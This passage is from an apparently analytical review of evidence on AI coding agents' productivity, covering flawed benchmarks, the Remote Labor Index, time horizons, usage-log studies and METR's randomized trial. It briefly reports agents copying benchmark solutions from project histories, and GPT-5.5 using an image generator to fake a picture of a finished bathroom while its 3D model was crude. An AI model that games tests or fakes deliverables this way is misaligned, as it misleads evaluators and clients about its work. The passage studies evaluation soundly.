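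The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the finding that maintainers would reject half the changes may not hold for later models. METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. That result is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release.

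### Why OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

Shortly before METR's study, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having already seen the answers.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One task failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

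OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the remaining tasks may contain more flaws. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had once estimated. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score 84% at most. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show progress.

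The second problem is contamination, meaning that a model's training data includes the test's tasks or solutions. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code that AI companies also use for training. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the instructions did not mention, along with the software version that introduced it. These examples prove that models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised any score.

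METR's maintainers found the tests too lenient, while OpenAI's engineers found them too strict. Both can be right, since a test can require a specific function name and still pass badly written code. Leniency raises scores and strictness lowers them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against it, and a commenter there later reported an audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then ran its own audit, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

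That audit makes the top score suspicious. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of the tasks were broken, including the 4.1% of all tasks whose tests were so lenient that an agent could pass without a full solution. If the other broken tasks had been impossible, no agent could have scored more than about 77%. The top score was higher, so some agents must have met requirements that the instructions left out or misstated, whether by luck, by good guesses or by finding the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

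OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to compare its models with its competitors' models. It published the retraction on 8 July 2026, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company released a new model the next day. But the February post named individual tasks that anyone can inspect, and the commenter's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found many faulty tasks.

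### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead of automated tests. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and files, and the judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

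When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cites newer comparisons that Anthropic published on 9 November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. All the published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

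| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise from 6 to 38 projects out of 240 is too large for chance to explain, since the 95% intervals are about 1% to 5% and about 12% to 21%, respectively. The one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

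As a measure of what AI could do, the 2.5% was badly out of date within a year, and the July figure lasted only four months. The 2.5% accurately described the agents of its day, so it needs a date and a model's name when quoted. Extrapolating the rise is just as risky, because the rate has doubled roughly every three months and at that pace would pass 100%, the maximum possible, in early 2027.

Better models account for only part of the increase, because the Center for AI Safety also changed how it ran them. The agents now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticizes each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because it costs more to run. These changes make the test more like real use, where people also choose the best available setup, but they make the new scores harder to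 compare with earlier ones.

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with an AI agent. It tuned this automated judge on older models, where people had accepted 3.3% of the work and the judge accepted about 3%. The judge accepted far too much work from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but it can't measure how much work they can do.

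The index also shows only whether an agent can finish a project alone. A study of Fable 5's suspension has more direct evidence about whether access to the model raised anyone's output.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent can earn most of the points for work that is still unusable, so a score of 65% with partial credit is not comparable to an automation rate of 41%, which gives no partial credit.

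### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report an average, but someone who gives an agent the same work every day needs to know how often it will succeed without a break. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is only 43%:

0.9⁸ = 0.43

An agent that succeeds at half of all six-hour tasks completes three in a row only 12.5% of the time, and *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) calls such an agent "essentially useless". That goes too far for work that is easy to check. If a failure is obvious and does no damage, a person can rerun the agent until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average. A 50% success rate is much more dangerous when nobody notices the failures.

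Real runs are not independent, because they share a model, a set of instructions and a working environment. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction today will probably misread it tomorrow, and a tool with the wrong permissions will fail every time. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. The table compares three imaginary agents that all average 90%. Its last column uses Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, (2p − 1)².

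| How the agent's 90% arises | Eight successes in eight runs of one task | At least one success in eight runs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | almost 100% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 58% | almost 100% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Clustering makes an unbroken run of successes on one task more likely but retries less useful. The last agent gains nothing by retrying a failed task. If the eight runs are instead eight different tasks drawn at random, all three agents have the same 43% chance of completing them all. The steps in one long job also affect each other. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, or the agent may notice and fix it. Multiplying success rates therefore gives only a rough estimate.

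Few published results show how reliably an agent completes the same task. OpenAI's audit shows that o3 was inconsistent on at least 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but faulty tests explain some of that inconsistency. The Terminal-Bench team ran each model three times per task and reported the average, but three runs are too few to measure how reliable an agent is on a given task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes all three runs 73% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so 97% of the time, so three passes barely help to tell them apart. In early 2026, Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency directly in 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than average scores.

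### Why strong models are harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person needs. METR's original method assumes that an agent's odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero and the agent succeeds half the time.

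In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. Those two figures imply a β of 0.37 and a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. The nine-second figure is unreliable because a few faulty tasks can flatten the whole curve, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that must succeed nearly every time.

The time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The assumption fails completely on the Remote Labor Index, where success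 does not fall as human working time rises.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed, and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap. This is less damaging than it sounds, because both models attempted similar tasks and a direct comparison of their results could still separate them.

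The horizon can also be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations of the task length that AI completes 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. However, Naam's benchmark figures were projected from a different index, not measured by METR, and the companies may divide their work into tasks differently.

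In March 2026 a METR researcher predicted, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the organization might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Once an agent passes nearly every task, its horizon depends on a handful of failures. If it fails 10 of 228 tasks and five of those 10 are faulty, its true failure rate is about half the measured rate. Longer tasks would help, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so researchers have to estimate how long people would take.

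Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to researchers' daily work, but grading them takes expert time and the experts may disagree, so an outsider cannot simply rerun the test.

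When evaluators run out of tests for the newest models, they have to rely more on what the developer is willing to tell them. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and that it probably could not fully automate AI research. The first conclusion rested mainly on one demanding programming task, together with a questionnaire and an interview in which Anthropic supplied the information. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

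## Usage records and natural experiments

Usage records show what people do with agents in their own work, whereas benchmarks test agents on tasks that researchers chose. A company's logs show who opened an agent on which day. GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, shows every proposed change and whether the project accepted it. These records cover thousands of people and don't rely on estimates from memory.

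Usage records don't show what an engineer would have accomplished without the agent. Researchers estimate this by comparing her work with other people's, or with her own in other weeks, but each comparison depends on an assumption that the records can't fully test.

### How logs can supply a counterfactual

Difference-in-differences compares the change among users with the change among non-users over the same period:

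effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose a team starts using an agent and goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15, while a team without one goes from 8 to 10. If we assume the first team would also have gained 2 without the agent, the estimated effect is 3. The teams don't need to start at the same level, but the estimate assumes that both would have changed equally without the agent, which is known as parallel trends. Researchers must also decide whether "equally" means by the same number or by the same percentage. If the first team would have added 2 pull requests, it would have reached 12, and the agent raised its output by 25%. If it would have grown by 25%, like the second team, it would have reached 12.5, and the agent raised its output by 20%.

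Researchers usually check whether adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared projects that adopted autonomous agents with similar projects that did not. Two months before the agents arrived, code in the projects that already used AI code editors had become more complex than code in the comparison group. The agents can't have caused that difference, and the authors acknowledge it as a limitation.

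Even when a study passes the check, something else that started at the same time as adoption could explain the result. For example, a developer may install Claude Code because they have decided to build an app in an unfamiliar programming language. Quispe and Xu (2026) raise this possibility about their own study of 5,346 developers, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*. The number of languages these developers worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, in the month they first used Claude Code. Quispe and Xu call this an association rather than a settled effect.

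When no single group of non-users resembles the users, researchers can build a synthetic comparison group. They take several groups of non-users, find the weighted combination that best matched the users' output before the tool arrived, and carry the weights forward:

expected output without the tool = w₁ × group 1 + w₂ × group 2 + …

The gap between actual and expected output is the estimated effect, provided that the old relationship between the groups would have continued.

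Researchers can also compare each person's weeks with the tool to the same person's weeks without it. Skill and seniority then cancel out because they barely change from week to week. Workload does change, so it could still explain any difference.

### Microsoft's early-2026 rollout

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) applies the last two methods to records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. In early 2026 these engineers began using two agents that programmers run by typing commands, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

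The study measures output in merged pull requests. This proxy has advantages over lines of code because somebody had to accept each change and wordier code does not raise the count. But a one-line fix counts as much as a major feature, and the count doesn't show whether the code caused problems later.

For the main estimate, the researchers defined adopters as engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had recently merged at least two pull requests. They sampled engineers who never used either tool, split them at random into ten groups, and averaged each group's daily output. They used data from the 461 days before the rollout to model how the adopters' output related to that of the ten groups, then used the model to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from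 14.5% to 33.7%.

Comparing the adopters with the ten groups cancels out the effect of a public holiday or a company-wide deadline, but not of a deadline that affects only the adopters. To look for such problems, the researchers ran a placebo test, pretending that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. A sound method should find no effect, and theirs found −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This is reassuring but imprecise, because the interval includes a bias of 8.6 points, which would make the true gain about 15% rather than 24%.

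The placebo test also doesn't address the main worry, which is that people may pick up a new tool when they expect to be busy. The adopters chose to start in January, perhaps because some of them had a lot of code to write that month. Nobody chose to start on the pretend date in October, so the test can only show whether the adopters were already diverging from their colleagues.

The same paper shows that engineers' choice to try Copilot CLI was not random. Engineers who created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who created none. Colleagues' use was the strongest predictor. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. This makes the main estimate slightly more credible, because an engineer who copies a colleague is not necessarily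 responding to her own workload. But colleagues often share projects and deadlines, so workload may still play a part.

The 24% describes early adopters, so it does not show what Microsoft would gain by pushing everyone else to use the tools. It also measures what these agents added to the AI the engineers already had, since they had used other versions of Copilot in their code editors for several years.

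When the researchers compared each engineer's own weeks, they found that engineers merged 15.0% more in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days of use. The researchers call this result an association. The 50.1% does not measure the effect of heavy use, because how much an engineer codes in a week affects both figures. An engineer who spends a week in meetings neither opens the agent nor merges much code, so her busy coding weeks would look better even if the agent did nothing.

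All three authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. This matters most for the comparison between Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The intervals are only a few points wide, so chance does not explain the difference. The authors suggest that engineers may give the two tools different work, and that Microsoft's own tool may suit its engineers better. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose their Claude Code licences. The company therefore had a stake in the comparison, which the authors acknowledge in general terms. Outsiders would need Microsoft's internal records to repeat the analysis.

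### A gain that faded

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a much less durable gain from Cursor, the AI code editor. The researchers searched GitHub for Cursor settings files and dated each project's adoption by the first such file. Using difference-in-differences, they compared 806 adopting projects with 1,380 that had similar histories but no sign of Cursor. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

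The code's problems lasted longer. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and a measure of the code's complexity by 42%, and neither fell back. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code to check. But code in Cursor projects was still about 9% more complex than code in other projects that grew as fast.

Code complexity rose by less than half after the early burst of work. Complex code is harder to change, so this increase might have slowed later work, but the paper estimates that complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit. The authors think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The study therefore measures the effect of adopting Cursor, including on projects that gave up on it, and provides less evidence about projects that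 kept using it.

Cursor may also not have caused some of the early gain that later faded. Developers tend to set up new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested for this with tools that contain no AI. Developers' commits rose by 137% in the first week after they subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub plan, and by 413% after they first used Docker, a tool for packaging software. The GitHub Pro increase then disappeared, and the Docker increase settled at 23%, which may be a real benefit. In the Cursor study, adding a settings file is itself a commit, so every adopting project was active in its first month by definition. When He and colleagues kept only months with at least one commit, the pattern remained but was weaker.

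Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with their own result, which they say did not fade. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, with widely overlapping intervals. The data are consistent with a steady gain or one that had shrunk by half, but they rule out a gain that had vanished by the third month, as it had in the Cursor study.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Microsoft engineers had newer agents. Another is that they were employees whose colleagues used the tools, whereas open-source volunteers can stop using a tool as soon as it frustrates them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also suggest that the Cursor average fell as the tool spread from enthusiasts to less keen users. This explanation is less convincing because He and colleagues count months from each project's own adoption date.

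The tools developers used before also matter. Agarwal and colleagues found that commits rose by 36% in projects where an autonomous agent was the first visible AI tool, but by only 3% in projects that had already used AI editors. Complexity rose in both groups. The second group had only 117 projects, and its standard error implies an interval from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more, so its small gain may not contradict the Microsoft result, in which engineers who had used AI editors for years still gained.

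### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In all of these studies, people chose when to start, a problem that a natural experiment avoids. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export control directive cut off every customer for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether a stronger model helps developers more than a weaker one.

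Hua found 297 developers who named Fable 5 in public pull requests in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Among the Fable 5 users, the share of pull requests that mentioned the model fell from 82% to under 1%, then recovered to 27% once access returned. Most had switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark.

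The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

These results are weaker evidence than they appear for the title's claim that better models brought no extra work. During the suspension, the developers already merged about 92% of their pull requests, so even a perfect model could have added only 8 points. A rise of 1.4 points means about a sixth fewer unmerged pull requests, and the top of the interval means about half as many.

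Merging was also a weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in this sample shows that a developer was satisfied with her own change. It is probably stronger evidence at Microsoft, where engineers regularly review each other's code. If Fable 5 wrote better code, the merge data would not show the improvement in cases where the developer would have merged the weaker version anyway.

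The merge rate also doesn't measure speed. If Fable 5 lets a developer finish ten pull requests in the time that eight used to take, and she still merges 92% of them, she gets 25% more work done at the same merge rate.

Hua anticipated the objection that the merge rate had little room to rise, and replied with outcomes that had more.

| Outcome | Source of the comparison | Change with the stronger model | Interval |
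|---|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days | Suspension | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within one hour | Suspension | 0.0 points | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Merged within 7 days, developers with unmerged work the week before | Upgrades | −1.3 points | −6.9 to +4.3 |
| Pull requests merged per week | Upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Pull requests that failed an automated check | Upgrades | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

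About 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour at the start, so that share could have risen substantially. But it partly reflects habit, since authors merged the typical pull request themselves in under half an hour, whichever model had helped. The failed checks are better evidence about quality because they don't depend on whether the author was satisfied.

The weekly count is the strongest reply because it has no upper limit and would reflect a gain in speed. However, it comes from the upgrades, because Hua had no reliable comparison group for this outcome in the suspension. Developers chose whether to switch in the upgrades, so the count lacks the advantage of a natural experiment. Hua argues that early switchers are probably good with new tools, which should bias the result in favour of the new model, yet the new model still showed no clear gain.

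The interval for the weekly count is also wide. Hua's data are compatible with a developer gaining either 2.4% or 10% from each model upgrade. Anthropic upgraded its Opus models five times between February and September 2026, so the developer would end up merging 13% more in the first case and 61% more in the second.

Another weakness is that only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests state in their description which model helped write them, and the suspension estimate uses only about 7% of the Fable 5 users' work. Hua repeated the analysis on all their pull requests and found a change of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But only 14% of those pull requests named Fable 5 before the suspension and 2% afterwards, so even a large benefit would have looked small.

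Hua's explanation is that developers mostly gave agents work that the older model could already do. The descriptions of their pull requests did not get longer or mention more files after the upgrades, which supports this explanation. If it is right, people benefit from a stronger model only once they trust it with harder work, which may take longer than the three days they had with Fable 5 before the suspension or the single week after each upgrade.

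The suspension study provides stronger grounds for inferring a cause than the Microsoft study, but its outcome is a weaker measure of how much work people did, so GRADE would call the evidence indirect. The results make a large effect on the merge rate unlikely, but they don't show whether Fable 5 helped people do more. The study also compares two strong models, so it can't show whether using an agent is better than using none.

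### From code to releases and downloads

Demirer and colleagues tracked how gains in writing code carried through to published software. They combined public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

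The study compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. By 2025, many developers without visible signs of AI use were probably using it privately, so a comparison group from the same year would have hidden part of the effect. However, any other difference between 2024 and 2025 may look like an effect of the tool.

The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

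| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests created | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | not measured | 30.5% |

The paper's best-known figures, 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, are rounded sums of gains measured in different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the sums assume that the gains can be added together.

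Each figure is also an average of individual percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to people who wrote little code before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 105%, but their combined commits rise only 12%. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose 217% for the least active quarter of adopters and 62% for the most active.

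MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes the gains in projects and releases as relative to developers who did not use AI. This is not quite right, because the comparison group for agents was developers in 2024, who may well have used chatbots or autocomplete.

The shrinking gains fit the idea that people are the bottleneck. An agent can write code quickly, but someone still has to review it, combine it with other work and decide that it is ready to publish. Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next, output at the next stage grows by:

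[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how much each stage depends on the one before it, and σ is how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and from that the formula predicts 54% more files changed (51% in the data) and, after four more stages, 9% more releases (10% in the data). With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, and releases by about 9%.

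The close fit is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers chose θ and σ to match the same numbers. The model also assumes that developers never move the time they save into later stages. With agents that work alongside the developer, releases rose 20%, compared with the model's prediction of about 9%, probably because these agents also help with the stages after writing code.

The percentages might shrink for other reasons too. AI may write longer code for the same job, which inflates the first row of the table without affecting the last. Releases take time, and the gain in releases was still growing gradually over the 30 weeks. A release is also a proxy, since one with ten new features counts the same as one with two. The release figure depends heavily on the tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but hardly at all among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's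 agent for working alongside the developer. The release figure also comes from a small part of the sample, because most developers had published no releases beforehand and had to be left out.

Demirer and colleagues used app store data to study the last step, from releases to use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. Yet the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The researchers measured use by downloads for Android and Chrome, and by ratings for iPhone apps because they did not have Apple's download figures. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

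This evidence on use is weaker than the evidence on developers because it compares app stores before and after agents arrived, with no comparison group of apps that agents could not have affected. It is also unclear from the data whether the additional apps are poor or are good but competing for limited attention. Neither app stores nor public GitHub projects cover the software that companies write for their own use, where a tool can be valuable with only a dozen users.

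## Randomized field trials

Developers often start using a new tool when they expect to write a lot of code, so usage records can make the tool seem responsible for work they would have done anyway. A randomized field trial avoids this by assigning the agent to people or tasks at random. The assignment doesn't depend on how busy, skilled or enthusiastic someone is, so these differences tend to even out between the groups as the trial grows. Unmeasured differences tend to even out too, whereas statistical adjustment can't be relied on to remove them.

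### What chance assignment leaves

Randomization protects the comparison only from the moment of assignment. It doesn't affect who agreed to take part or which tasks they brought, and people can undo some of the protection later by dropping out or ignoring their assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways trials of AI can lose this protection: people in the comparison group use AI anyway, teammates pass on what they learned from it, or the supplier updates the model halfway through.

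Suppose AI cuts the time for a task from 100 minutes to 80, but people secretly use it on a quarter of the tasks where the trial forbids it. All the tasks where AI was forbidden then average 95 minutes, and the measured saving shrinks from 20% to 16%.

Participants also know whether they have AI, and may try harder with the method they hope will do better. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to rerun the code behind 20 published papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes by hand. They were faster with the agent, but all five had co-authored the study. They published detailed session logs, so outsiders can look for signs of uneven effort, but the logs can't rule it out.

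Researchers must also decide whether to randomize tasks or people. If they randomize tasks, they can compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill cancel out and a small trial can be informative. If they randomize people, they need many more participants, but those assigned the agent can organize their whole week around it.

### METR's 2025 trial

Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead measured how long developers took to finish tasks that the developers had defined before learning whether they could use AI.

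The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. These mature projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and asked each for a list of real work, such as bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less. Developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they would do it with or without AI. They recorded their screens, submitted the work for the project's usual review, and reported how long they had spent, including time on any changes the reviewer asked for.

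Developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, on 136 of the 246 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs somewhat from the effect of using an agent. Developers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. In a sample of screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks, they prompted no model in about 16%. If permission to use AI had no effect on the tasks without prompts, its effect on the rest was about a fifth larger than the average across all AI-allowed tasks.

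Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate comes from this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time. The last term adjusts for difficulty. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Developers made these forecasts before the coin toss, so AI cannot have affected them, and adjusting for them is safe. The drop from 34% to 19% shows that two groups can be uneven by chance even with 246 tasks.

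Becker and colleagues tested whether flaws in the trial could have produced the slowdown.

| Possible flaw | Check | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their time | Used the length of screen recordings instead | 25% longer, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Developers abandoned some tasks | Kept only developers who finished every assigned task | 21% longer |
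| Some tasks had not been reviewed by the end | Assumed an extra hour of revisions with AI, or without it | 14% or 23% longer |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Kept only developers who used a similar editor without AI | 24% longer |

Developers also used AI in three of 54 recorded tasks that were supposed to be done without it, at least once by accident. These violations were too rare to matter much, and they would have made the two groups look more alike.

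### Why AI felt faster

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, while outside experts had predicted a larger saving. The measured result was a 19% slowdown, so the developers' estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the interval, their estimate was off by 22 points.

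The developers knew which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to notice because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

One participant, who maintains a project of about a million lines, completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. With AI, a job he had expected to take 30 minutes took over four hours. Without it, a bug fix took 6 minutes instead of the expected 20, and an infrastructure job took 90 instead of 60. Because his estimates were so far off in both directions, he could not have detected a 19% effect from his own work. He first thought the trial's result might have been due to chance, then decided that the average over all the tasks was a better guide than his own memory.

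The screen recordings suggest where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

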